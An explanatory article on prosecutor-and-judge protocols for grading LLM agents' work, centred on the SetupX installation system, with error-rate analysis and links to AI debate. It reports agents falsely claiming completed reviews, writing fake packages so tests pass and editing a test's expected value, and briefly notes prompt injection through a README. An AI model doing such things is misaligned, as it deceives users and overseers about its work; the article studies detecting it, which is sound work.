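# Prosecutor and judge protocols for verifying the work of LLM agents

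## Grading the work of AI agents

A prosecutor and judge protocol is a procedure for checking an AI system's finished work. One language model investigates the work and files charges, each naming a specific alleged defect and the evidence for it. A second model checks every charge and upholds or dismisses it. The procedure exists because AI agents often report success when their work is defective, and the people who give them tasks rarely follow every step.

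A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An agent is an LLM that works on a task over many steps by running commands or using other tools. The software around the model, usually called the harness, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results.

### An example: installing a software project

Suppose a user gives an agent a fresh Linux machine and the source code of a Python project, and asks it to install the project so that its documented features run. The agent reads the instructions, installs packages, hits a version conflict, tries an older version, runs some tests and stops. The trajectory is the record of the agent's messages, its commands and their results. The end state is the packages, files and settings on the machine when the agent stops.

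The transcript and the outcome can disagree. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends by saying that the flight is booked. Success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Success in the installation task likewise depends on whether the features run on the machine as the agent left it.

*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the named prosecutor and judge protocol, defines "run" in terms of F, the set of everything the project declares as runnable, such as its test suite and documented commands. An environment E is valid if E is a reproducible container image (a packaged copy of the machine's software) and, for every f in F, running f in E produces no failure that the setup caused. A missing compiler therefore counts against the agent, but a bug in the project's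 own code does not. A grader who sees an error message has to work out whether the setup caused it, and may miss errors by trying only half of the documented commands.

### False passes, false failures and the direction of the terms

The ground truth is the correct label for a piece of work, in this case whether the installation is sound. Researchers get it from human experts, from errors they planted or from reliable tests. A false pass is defective work that the grading procedure accepts, and a false failure is sound work that it rejects. A verdict is missing when the agent or a checker times out, crashes, refuses or gives unreadable output, and whoever runs the benchmark has to decide how to count these cases.

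Take 100 installations, 30 of them defective, and a grader that rejects 25 (the numbers are invented):

| | Grader rejects | Grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Defective (30) | 20 | 10 (false passes) |
| Sound (70) | 5 (false failures) | 65 |

Recall is the share of defective installations that the grader rejects, here 20 of 30, or 67%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are correct, here 20 of 25, or 80%. Both figures are needed to judge a grader, because one that rejects everything has perfect recall but a precision of only 30%. For single charges, precision is the share of charges that identify a real defect, and recall is the share of real defects identified by at least one charge.

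Papers differ on whether a "positive" is work that should pass or work that should fail. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write checking programs, it is work that should pass. *Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) follows the same convention, so on one set of tasks its 66.67% recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted, and its 57.14% specificity is the share of failures it caught. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, trains detectors to find failures, so a "positive" there is a defect. Below, precision and recall always refer to defects, and "false pass" and "false failure" replace "false positive" and "false negative".

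### The agent's own report

The easiest way to grade the installation is to accept the self-claim, meaning the system's own signal that it succeeded. This may be a closing message, a completed build or an exit code of 0, the number a program returns when it ends without an error. Accepting a self-claim takes no extra work, and the agent that makes it had access to the whole trajectory.

The claim can be false despite that access. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks and checked the transcripts to see which files the agents had opened. They counted a file as opened if the transcript showed even one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, 67.9% of 1,140 runs still left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a full review and another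 27.5% did not mention the gap, although the prompt had asked the agents to report how they scoped the review. The runs with a false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of the runs that covered every file.

Agents can easily skim files in a review, so the rate may not apply to other work. The rate is lower in ordinary programming sessions, but still high. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, the agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every SQL statement it was meant to run, because each chunk began with a comment, and the user discovered the failure when they restarted the server.

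Agents often check their work before they stop, but use a test that is too easy. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to install the software behind 51 published research papers so that a chosen experiment would run. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent had ended the run itself, often after testing a different or weaker target than the task required. In the installation example, such an agent would stop after importing the main package without an error, without trying the documented commands.

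### Fixed tests and human review

Fixed tests are checks written in advance that a program applies the same way each time. Anthropic's guide lists their strengths as speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility, and their main weakness as brittleness when valid work takes an unexpected form. In the guide's example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991… After repairs, the model scored 95%. Part of that rise came from a less restrictive harness, so only some of the 53 points were false failures.

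False passes arise when the tests cover less than the task. Repo2Run, an earlier installation system, checks an environment with a command that imports the test files and lists the tests without executing them, so an installation can pass that check and still fail every test. Running the tests fixes this problem, but an agent can still pass them by faking a missing dependency. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) demonstrated this with projects that could not be installed legitimately because each required a package that the agent had no way to obtain. With unmodified versions of Repo2Run and the SetupX setup agent, the tests still passed in 15 of 16 runs each, because the agents wrote a fake package in place of the missing one. In a separate trial on a real project, an agent invented a secret key and then edited the expected value in the test to match it.

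Better tests exist, but someone has to write them for each new project. For each DeployBench task, Wang and colleagues hand-wrote a hidden check that reruns a small version of the paper's experiment on the end state. For one paper on fine-tuning language models, the check trains on 64 examples for three steps and requires a particular output file that only the paper's own method produces. A reference installation passes the check on all 51 tasks, which is direct evidence against false failures, at least for that one way of solving each task. Protection against false passes depends on the design of the checks.

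Human reviewers can consider context that no test author foresaw, and much ground truth comes from them, but they are slow. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three experts assess the output of three code-writing systems on 55 tasks. The first round took about 58 hours, and pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the judgments. Reaching a consensus took another 28.5 hours, which brought the total to about half an hour of expert time per run. The researchers accept that some errors probably remain in the labels.

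### LLM judges that read and LLM judges that investigate

An LLM judge is any model that grades output. In its simplest form, it sees only the work and the supplied context, such as a list of criteria, and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is the context, and ŷ is the verdict.

Having a model read the log is already a better way to grade an installation than checking the exit code. A test runner normally returns an error code if a single test fails, even when the cause is a bug in the project. A model that reads the log can distinguish a failed assertion from a missing package. For a similar reason, *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to grade installations. Its criterion is whether the test suite ran to completion, which the exit code alone does not show.

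The weakness of relying on text is that it may be incomplete and that the agent being graded wrote much of it. Advani found that judges rated customer-service tasks as more likely complete when the transcripts contained confident closing language, whether or not the agent had done the job. Bhonsle and colleagues report that their own system, which collects evidence from the agent's log, sometimes mistook a passage from the agent's plan for proof that the agent had carried it out.

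The remedy is to let the judge gather its own evidence. You et al. define Agent-as-a-Judge as an evaluator that runs explicit checks and uses the results to reach its verdict. At each step t, the evaluator has a state s_t, which starts with the work and any supplied context. It chooses an action a_t from a policy π(· | s_t), receives an observation o_t, and updates the state to s_{t+1}. After the last step T, it gives a verdict ŷ = g(s_T). In the installation example, the first action might be to import the main package. If the observation is an error about a missing library, the next action might be to search the machine for that library.

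At least one action must obtain evidence, verify a specific point or reassess a judgment in light of another check. This excludes asking five models for an overall score and taking a vote. The term is broader than "judge with tools" because it includes a model that only rereads another model's reasons, even if that model cannot run commands. A prosecutor and judge pair meets both the broader and the narrower definition.

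A judge that can run commands can catch a missing library that doesn't appear in the log, but it may not use that ability unless told to. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents a web browser and asked them to find and fix bugs in web applications. Without an explicit instruction to test in the browser, one model opened it on 2 of 200 tasks. These agents were repairing software, not grading it, but a judge built on the same models may well have the same habit. A judge with write access may also install a missing package in order to continue, which removes the defect it should have reported.

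Researchers originally evaluated language systems with human ratings and with automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a text with reference texts by rule. In 2023, work such as MT-Bench and G-Eval used LLMs in place of the human raters. Zhuge and colleagues introduced the name Agent-as-a-Judge in October 2024 for agents that evaluate code-writing agents.

### Why split the work between two models

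A single investigating judge has two jobs. It has to find whatever is wrong with the installation, which is an open search because any of a hundred commands might fail, with no indication of which. It also has to decide whether a suspected defect is real. This is a narrower task, since one or two commands may settle a claim such as "The command-line tool crashes because library X is absent." The prosecutor and judge protocol is based on the idea that these jobs differ enough in difficulty to justify separate models. The prosecutor can then search broadly and accept some loss of precision, because the judge can reject the false charges.

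Yao and colleagues provide the best evidence that finding a bug is harder than repairing it. Given only the name of a product area, five agents repaired the target bug without breaking nearby features in 35.0% to 51.5% of tasks. Given a description of the bug, all five succeeded in about 96%. Across fourteen agents, the agent reached the feature containing the bug in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. In one application, a shared project board did not appear in the recipient's sidebar. The researchers inspected the runs of four agents, all of which reached the empty sidebar. Two treated it as a bug, one moved on without comment, and one classed it as intended because the existing unit tests expected no update.

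The same benchmark includes a verifier agent that performs something close to a narrow check. It follows written steps in the browser and applies explicit pass and fail criteria. Its verdicts came within one percentage point of ideal, both on applications with the bug and on correctly repaired ones. However, people wrote those steps and had confirmed every bug by hand, whereas a judge in the protocol receives charges from another model, some of which are false or vague.

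In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose a related hypothesis, that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work. They tested this by giving people exam questions. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.29% for those who answered directly to 82.50% for those who compared two answers, and to 90.62% for those who compared two critiques, in about the same time per question. Much of this gain comes from having more people's work to look at. The advantage of the last stage shrinks to between 0 and 4 points across the five subjects when it is compared with a majority vote among critiques at equal total effort. The team also found notable limitations in these higher-order critiques when AI models took over all the roles, though those models are now old.

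The case for splitting the work is therefore still a hypothesis. There is decent evidence that search is hard for agents, but it doesn't show whether a model can reliably sort true charges from false ones. Two models may also make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same cases, so that the second adds less than its accuracy suggests. A misleading unit test like the one behind the sidebar error could deceive both the prosecutor and the judge, and if the prosecutor never files the charge, the judge has nothing to check.

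## How the prosecutor and judge protocol works

Zhou and colleagues built the protocol as the second of three phases in SetupX, their system for installing software projects. In the first phase, a setup agent works inside a Docker container, an environment isolated from the host machine. The agent can run shell commands, set environment variables, try fixes from a database of earlier installations, and return the container to a saved snapshot. It can also call a verifier, a second agent that runs the project's tests and distinguishes failures caused by the setup from faults in the project itself. The setup agent may finish only after the verifier approves the environment.

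In the second phase, the prosecutor and the judge review the finished container. In the third phase, another model extracts lessons from the run, including the charges, and adds them to the database.

The verifier gives the setup agent feedback while it works, so the agent can keep adjusting the environment until the verifier approves, including by adapting to whatever the verifier overlooks. The prosecutor adds a check that the agent cannot adapt to within a single run, because it starts only after the agent has stopped.

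The same review can grade other installation tools. The experiment scripts in the SetupX repository let a tool such as Claude Code do the setup, then take over its container, run the SetupX verifier and start the review. The software skips the second phase for projects that depend on several other repositories. According to the paper, whether a group of connected services works depends on several containers at once, which the protocol doesn't cover, so three evaluators inspected those installations instead. The README gives a less convincing reason, that these tasks involve only setup and not code review, although the review judges setups in ordinary cases too.

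### Setup failures and project defects

Leaving aside the requirement that the environment be reproducible, the SetupX definition of a valid environment E can be written as

valid(E) ⇔ for every f in F, s(f, E) = 0,

where F is everything that the project declares as runnable, and s(f, E) is 1 if running f in E produces a failure that the setup caused, and 0 otherwise. One f with s(f, E) = 1 is enough to show that E is invalid. To show that E is valid, a reviewer would have to try every f. The two roles follow this asymmetry: the prosecutor searches for a counterexample, and the judge confirms or rejects each one it proposes. An acquittal means that the search produced no confirmed counterexample, which is weaker than proof that the installation is sound.

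The difficult part of the definition is deciding whether the setup "caused" the failure. Zhou and colleagues distinguish setup defects from bugs in the project, missing optional dependencies and missing data from external services. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to decide whether f would have run under a different setup that the project allows. For example, if a project fails with the newest version of a library but works with an older version that it also permits, the agent should have installed the older one, but if it fails with every permitted version, the fault is in the project.

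An error message can suggest the wrong cause. One of the projects in the SetupX study, the business software ERPNext, depends on a framework whose latest source code requires Python 3.14. The container came with Python 3.11, and an agent that kept this default version got a syntax error when it tried to install the framework. A syntax error normally indicates a mistake in the code, but here the code was correct and the installed version of Python was too old.

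### The prosecutor's investigation

The prosecutor is instructed to be sceptical of both the setup agent and the verifier, since either may make mistakes, take shortcuts or deceive itself. It has to collect its own evidence in the container, following every step in a fixed series.

It first identifies the programming language and build tool, because they determine how to test the project correctly. Many Python projects keep their packages in a virtual environment, a separate directory with its own copy of the `python` command. A reviewer who runs the system's `python` instead will not find those packages, even if the agent installed them correctly.

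Next, the prosecutor checks that the core dependencies are available, tries the commands in the project's README, and runs the test suite. Each step covers something that the others may miss. Importing a package shows that it loads, but not that the project can use it. The README's commands start the program as a user would, which many test suites never do. The tests run much more of the code, but often silently skip a feature when a dependency is missing.

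The paper's main text and the prompt in its appendix both include these four steps but differ on the rest. In the main text, the prosecutor also reviews the trajectory before checking the dependencies, and files charges with evidence at the end. The prompt has no separate step for the trajectory. Under the prompt, the prosecutor must instead sort the failures by category after the test run and check whether the verifier's conclusion is credible. The two lists may describe the same procedure, since checking the verifier's conclusion involves reading the verifier's record and, according to the README, the review runs on the verifier's transcript.

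The difference could still matter for some defects, because the verifier's transcript covers the tests near the end of the run, while the setup agent's trajectory shows how it built the environment. For example, tests can pass with the fake packages in Matter's experiments. The quickest way to discover the substitution is to read the part of the trajectory where the agent wrote the package.

A prosecutor that is unsure whether the setup caused a failure follows the rule "when in doubt, prosecute", which favours recall over precision. Sorting failures by category can reduce recall, because a prosecutor that confidently misclassifies a setup failure as a project bug will drop the charge before the judge sees it.

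### The judge's check

The judge takes the charges one at a time. For each, it runs one or two commands to establish whether the charge holds, then upholds or dismisses it. It may not conduct an open investigation of its own. If u_i is 1 when the judge upholds charge i and 0 when it dismisses it, the verdict on n charges is

guilty if u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n ≥ 1, and not guilty otherwise.

The number and seriousness of the upheld charges do not affect the verdict. A run with no charges passes without a ruling on the evidence, and a timeout counts as a failure.

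The judge upholds a charge only if it can reproduce the failure and finds that the setup caused it. Under the definition of a valid environment, the judge dismisses the charge if the failure comes from a bug in the project, a missing optional dependency, or an unavailable external service.

The limit on the judge's commands keeps it from becoming a second prosecutor. A judge that could explore the container freely might add new allegations that nobody would check. The limit also makes the verdict easy to audit, because a person can read the charge, the commands and the ruling together. However, it prevents the judge from repairing an incomplete investigation. You et al. describe this as a general risk of sequential designs, in which a flaw in an early output constrains every later judgment.

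### An example with three charges

Suppose the project is a small Python tool that downloads weather records (the project and the results are invented). Its configuration file lists the package netCDF4 as required and matplotlib as an optional extra for drawing charts. The README documents one command, `weather fetch`. One test downloads a record from a public weather server.

The setup agent reports success. The prosecutor finds three problems and files a charge for each, with the error message as evidence.

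| Charge | What the judge runs and finds | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| netCDF4 is missing, so `weather fetch` crashes | Importing netCDF4 fails; the configuration file lists it as required | Upheld |
| matplotlib is missing | Importing matplotlib fails; the configuration file lists it only as an optional extra | Dismissed: optional dependency |
| The download test fails | A request to the weather server times out; a request to another website succeeds | Dismissed: external service |

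The verdict is guilty because one upheld charge is enough. If the agent had installed netCDF4, the prosecutor could have filed only the other two charges, and the run would have passed.

All three failures are real, so a judge that only reproduced them would uphold every charge. The first command in each of the top two rows gives the same kind of result, so the ruling depends on the second command, and even that may not settle it. If the README also documented `weather plot`, the missing matplotlib would break something the project declares runnable, and the definition would seem to count that as a setup failure despite the "optional" label.

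The download test is even harder to judge. Broken network settings in the container would cause a similar timeout, and that would be a fault in the setup. The request to another website makes this unlikely, but doesn't rule out an incorrect server address in an environment variable. The judge has also used both of its commands without rerunning the test, so it relies on the prosecutor for the error message.

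### Access to the container

Both the prosecutor and the judge can run commands in the container. This is meant to prevent false passes when a log omits the decisive evidence and false failures when the prosecutor misreads an error. Cui, Huang and colleagues measured the effect of such access in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), using a verifier for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The verifier agreed with the benchmark's test scripts on 83.1% of a stronger agent's runs when it had tools for interacting with the environment, and on 78.5% when it had none. On a weaker agent's runs, agreement fell from 85.0% to 79.2% without the tools.

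Removing only the shell and Python tools lowered performance by about one point or less, because the verifier could still click through the interface. An installation usually lacks that alternative, so shell access probably matters more there. The scripts also reject some successful runs, which makes the absolute figures less reliable than the differences.

You et al. list prompt injection, misuse of tools and unintended side effects as dangers of access. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in text that it reads as data. The prosecutor has to read the README, which could contain such instructions.

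A more ordinary problem is that an agent's checks can change the environment being checked. The verifier in the first phase may not install packages, change the configuration or edit the project, and may write files only in a temporary directory. The prompts in the paper's appendix do not place equivalent restrictions on the prosecutor or the judge, although the complete prompts may do so. A prosecutor that installs a missing test runner might add the package whose absence was the defect, or replace a library with an incompatible version and so create a defect that the setup agent did not cause. If the judge works in the same container, its checks will confirm the altered state.

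Banning all writes is impractical because test suites routinely create caches, temporary files and databases. *VeriCUA* (2026), a verification system for agents that use computers, shows two ways to limit the damage. On a live machine, its verifier can use only commands from a fixed list, and the software compares digests (short fingerprints of the relevant data) from before and after the check. In its Android tests, the system saves the device's final state and runs the verification on that snapshot, so every repetition starts from the same point.

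A fixed list of reading commands would be too narrow for a prosecutor that has to run a project's tests. Snapshots, which SetupX already uses in its first phase, would fit better. Giving the judge a fresh copy of the container as the setup agent left it would keep the prosecutor's changes out of the ruling. However, a Docker snapshot saves files but not running processes, so a database that the setup agent had started would be off in the copy. Cui and colleagues also found that checking mostly requires reading rather than writing. They could run several checks in a row on one machine, with the verifier barred from altering key evidence, and taking a majority vote among these checks improved the verifier's accuracy.

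### What the prosecutor learns from the trajectory

The trajectory helps the prosecutor find defects that are not visible in the end state. It also exposes the prosecutor to the setup agent's account of its own work, which may make the prosecutor investigate less. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), a framework for agents that operate graphical interfaces, the verifier instead shares none of the acting agent's reasoning and judges from fresh screenshots. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges with tools, the judge's prompt includes a summary of the agent's trajectory, followed by an instruction to check the current state. SetupX is closer to *AJ-Bench*, but divides the work between two roles.

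*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of verification with and without the agent's trajectory. In both conditions, the verifier had read-only tools for inspecting the environment after the agent had worked in it. On 150 recorded computer tasks, it made an average of 24.1 tool calls without the trajectory and 12.6 with it. The average number of calls that gathered evidence fell from 18.5 to 7.4. The model, tools and budget were the same, so the trajectory led the verifier to inspect less. In one browser task, the verifier found the harm without the trajectory but missed it when the trajectory was included.

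Fewer calls need not mean worse verdicts, because a trajectory can show a verifier where to look. The researchers also had the verifiers judge whether the agents had completed their tasks, which is closer to what the prosecutor does. The following counts come from nearly the same tasks with and without the trajectory:

| Verifier's model | Trajectory | False passes | False failures |
|---|---|---|---|
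| DeepSeek | Withheld | 10 of 98 | 15 of 49 |
| DeepSeek | Shown | 1 of 101 | 19 of 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Withheld | 8 of 44 | 10 of 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | Shown | 8 of 43 | 4 of 31 |

The trajectory improved overall agreement with the human labels for both models, from 83% to 87% and from 76% to 84%. But it reduced false passes for one model and false failures for the other, so these results don't show which error it would reduce in SetupX.

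Some defects can't be detected without the trajectory. In another of Setia and colleagues' tasks, the agent had deleted documents, and the verifier that didn't see the trajectory could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. Across three sets of tasks with 127 confirmed harms, a verifier that saw only the environment caught 33 that a judge of the trajectory missed, while the trajectory judge caught 10 that the verifier missed. Setia and colleagues therefore recommend running the two checks separately and flagging a run if either finds harm. On the set with human labels, this falsely flagged 15 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 for the trajectory judge alone. A prosecutor and judge protocol could use two prosecutors, only one of which sees the trajectory. The judge would then have to remove the extra false charges.

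Designers also have to decide how much of the agent's own commentary to include. Cui and colleagues gave their verifier a summary of what the agent had observed and done, without its plans. When they supplied the original reasoning instead, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the weaker agent's runs and by only 0.3 on the stronger agent's. Commentary seems to reduce accuracy more when the agent often misunderstands its situation.

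SetupX's prompt makes every step mandatory, which gives some protection against a prosecutor that reads the trajectory and investigates no further. A model might still skip steps. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, most runs left files unopened, and many of those runs still claimed a full review.

### Charges without a defence

No one argues for the setup agent, so the judge can't be persuaded by a defender's excuse to drop a valid charge. That concern is reasonable, given Advani's finding that confident closing language made judges rate tasks as more likely complete. But the judge must also find every fact in the agent's favour alone. In the weather example, a defender could immediately point out that matplotlib is optional, while the judge has to think of checking the configuration file and has only one or two commands to do it.

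The judge risks adopting the prosecutor's interpretation along with its evidence. Xie, Zhang and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026). In one experiment, eight models wrote rulings on real US Supreme Court cases after the researchers inserted a false procedural fact into one side's arguments but left the case record correct. The models repeated the false fact as true in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. This is encouraging for charges that a judge can check against a file or a command's output. However, some models may have remembered the famous cases, in which case the result is weaker evidence that they checked the record.

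The models did worse when they had to weigh the quality of others' writing. In a second experiment, they decided whether to accept scientific papers after reading four reviews. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one specific review argued for it. The models sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions. From the paper alone, they would have gone against the conference's decision in 31%, so the reviews raised the rate by about 17 percentage points. Explicit instructions to decide independently removed this increase.

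The judge does both kinds of task. It checks facts, such as whether netCDF4 can be imported, and makes judgments, such as whether a dependency is "core" or a crash is the setup's fault. A long list of charges might also influence the judge as the vague majority did, even though SetupX requires a separate check of each. The results of Xie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the judge's duties matters, and the SetupX prompt plainly requires the judge to check every charge and not take over the prosecutor's role.

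### One model in both roles

The README's basic configuration names a single chat model for the whole system, so by default the prosecutor and the judge use the same model but differ in their instructions and in what they see. Using one model is simple, and it makes the judge as capable of understanding a technical charge as the prosecutor was of writing it. Separate instructions may also reduce the model's bias toward a position it has already taken, because the judge starts without an earlier finding of its own.

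The protocol does not remove gaps in knowledge that the prosecutor and judge share. Suppose an obscure package is installed under one name and imported under another, and the model doesn't know this. The prosecutor tries to import it under the wrong name, gets an error and files a charge. The judge repeats the command, gets the same error and upholds the charge. The judge's check adds nothing because both roles ran the same mistaken test. A shared gap can also produce a false pass if the prosecutor doesn't recognise a defect.

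The overlap is greatest when the setup agent uses that model too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, warns that using the acting model as the only judge creates correlated errors and an incentive to rationalise its own actions. SetupX is less exposed to rationalisation because its reviewers are told to be sceptical and can test the container. Correlated errors remain possible, and could also make comparisons between tools unfair, because a reviewer may overlook more mistakes by an agent built on its own model than by one built on another. Using a different model for the judge would address shared errors in the rulings, but only a different prosecutor could find the defects that the first one missed.

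## How the pass rule turns errors and timeouts into a score

In the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues ran, an installation passes if the prosecutor files no charge or the judge rejects every charge, and fails on a timeout or any guilty verdict. The caption of the table with each project's result also lists missing evaluation data as a reason for failure. The table uses the same cross for all of these failures, so a reader can't tell whether the judge confirmed a defect or the review never finished.

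A tool's score is the share of its runs that pass. Wrong verdicts can raise or lower the score, and so can the way runs without a verdict are counted. The examples below use invented inputs, except for numbers taken from a named study.

### From single charges to whole runs

Suppose that a sound installation draws k groundless charges, and that the judge wrongly upholds each one with probability a, independently of the others. The run passes only if the judge gets all k charges right, which has probability (1 − a)^k. The rate of false failures is therefore

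f = 1 − (1 − a)^k.

(In the definition of a valid environment, f stood for a runnable item. From here on it is a rate.) With k = 3 and a = 0.05, f is about 0.143. A judge that is right about 95% of groundless charges still fails one sound installation in seven. Other values of k and a give these rates of false failures:

| Groundless charges per run | a = 0.01 | a = 0.05 | a = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
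| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 89.3% |

In practice k varies from run to run, and a sound run that draws no charges can't fail. If half of the sound runs draw six groundless charges and the other half draw none, the average is still three, but f falls to 13.2%. Putting the average number of charges into the formula therefore overstates f a little.

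For a defective installation, let r be the probability that the prosecutor finds the real defect and charges it, and u the probability that the judge upholds that charge. The rate of false passes is

g = 1 − ru.

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.9, g is 0.28. This excludes lucky convictions, in which the judge wrongly upholds a groundless charge against an installation that is defective for some other reason. If each defective installation also faces three groundless charges, lucky convictions lower g to 0.24. In a lucky conviction, the score is right by accident, and anyone who used the upheld charge to repair the installation would fix the wrong thing.

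The formula also assumes one defect per installation. With two defects, each independently leading to an upheld charge with probability 0.72, g drops to 0.28², or about 8%. With the same reviewer, a tool that typically fails by leaving out one package will therefore have a larger share of its failures passed than a tool that leaves several things broken.

If q is the true success rate, the pass rate is

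p = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g.

With q = 0.8, this gives 0.8 × 0.857 + 0.2 × 0.28, or about 0.742. Out of 100 installations, the expected numbers are:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (80) | 68.6 | 11.4 |
| Defective (20) | 5.6 | 14.4 |

The score is only six points too low, because the false passes offset about half of the false failures. The individual verdicts are much less reliable than that six-point error suggests, since 11.4 of the 25.8 failures, or 44%, are sound installations. These errors might not change a ranking of tools, but a developer who sent every failed installation back for repair would often send back good work.

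### What the judge cannot repair

Because u is at most 1, g is at least 1 − r. If the prosecutor finds 80% of real defects, even a perfect judge passes 20% of the defective installations, because it rules only on the charges it receives.

Lowering this limit requires raising r. The instruction "when in doubt, prosecute" raises r, but it also raises k. Suppose a more aggressive prosecutor finds 95% of defects instead of 80%, and files eight groundless charges per run instead of three. With the same judge, false passes fall from 28% to 14.5%, but false failures rise from 14.3% to 33.7%. If 80% of the installations are sound, the share of wrong verdicts rises from 17% to 30%. The more aggressive prosecutor reduces that share only if the judge upholds fewer than about one groundless charge in 140.

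But if the tool is weak and only 30% of its installations are sound, the same change lowers the share of wrong verdicts from 24% to 20%. A prosecutor tuned on a tool that usually fails may therefore be too aggressive for one that usually succeeds.

### Correlated errors

The judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the prosecutor. Suppose each misreads a harmless warning as a setup failure 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both misread it in 1% of cases, but if they always misread it in the same cases, both do so in 10% and the judge filters out none of the prosecutor's mistakes.

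Shared errors increase false failures but reduce false passes. If the prosecutor and the judge each recognise 80% of defects independently, 64% of defects lead to a guilty verdict. If they recognise the same 80%, the figure rises to 80%, because the judge no longer throws out charges that the prosecutor got right. Neither of them recognises the remaining 20% of defects.

Testing the judge on randomly chosen false claims would underestimate a, the chance that it upholds a false claim. The prosecutor files only the false claims it finds convincing, and a judge that is a similar model may find them convincing too. If a is 0.3 rather than 0.05, three groundless charges produce a false failure 66% of the time.

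A judge's rulings within one run can also depend on each other, which lowers f. If all three groundless charges come from one misunderstanding, such as using the wrong `python` command, the judge may accept or reject them all together. In that case f equals a, or 5%.

A different model would probably help, but its errors would be far from independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. In Song's own experiment on reviewing code and documents, the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when both came from the same model and by 37% to 46% when they came from different models.

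### When a weak judge can rely on stronger arguers

Computer scientists have studied a similar arrangement since the 1980s, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. A verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The proof system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with low probability.

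The prosecutor is the prover and the judge is the verifier for the claim "this installation is defective". A soundness error means that a working installation fails, and a completeness error means that a defective one passes. The claim suits this arrangement because one confirmed counterexample is enough to prove a defect.

The opposite claim, that the installation is sound, covers every documented command. Interactive proofs can establish some claims of this kind. Shamir showed in 1990 that they let a verifier limited to polynomial time, which grows moderately with the size of the problem, check any claim in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The method turns the claim into equations about polynomials, so that a false statement anywhere is very likely to show up at a randomly chosen point. A Python project has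 no such structure. A missing library may break only one command in a hundred, and a check of one random command would probably miss it.

Debate uses a second arguer instead. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a judge picks the winner. In their idealised model, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. A judge who inspects a single argument can decide only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. The advantage comes from rebuttal. If a debater makes a claim about all cases, the judge doesn't have to check them all, because the opponent will point out a counterexample if one exists.

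The prosecutor and judge protocol would benefit from rebuttal when the cause of a failure is in dispute. The setup is to blame for a crash if even one permitted version of a library works, so the judge would have to rule out every permitted version to show that the crash is a bug in the project. It can't do that with its one or two commands. In a debate, the prosecutor could answer a dismissal by producing a version that works. In SetupX the judge's ruling is final, so a charge is much stronger if it includes the working version from the start.

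SetupX also doesn't meet several of the theory's other assumptions. Optimal play requires arguers that are able and motivated to win, which in practice means training each side on the outcome, but SetupX only instructs a general-purpose model to be sceptical. Soundness has to hold against the most misleading possible prover, whereas a value of a measured with one prosecutor covers only the mistakes that prosecutor makes. The theory also assumes that the judge decides the last remaining point correctly, which a and u give reason to doubt.

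Optimal play may also demand an unrealistic amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. These protocols require the disputed task to break down into steps that the judge can check one at a time. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had described a related difficulty, in which an arguer constructs a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate. A charge that rests on a long chain of reasoning about package versions could have the same problem, even if the prosecutor is honest.

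Interactive proofs reduce errors by repeating the questioning with fresh random choices. If three judges voted on each charge and erred independently, a would fall from 0.05 to about 0.007 and u would rise from 0.9 to 0.972. False failures would drop from 14.3% to 2.2%, but false passes would drop only from 28% to 22%, because the prosecutor causes most of them. Three runs of one model are a poor substitute for three independent judges, because voting can't correct a misunderstanding that the model repeats in every run.

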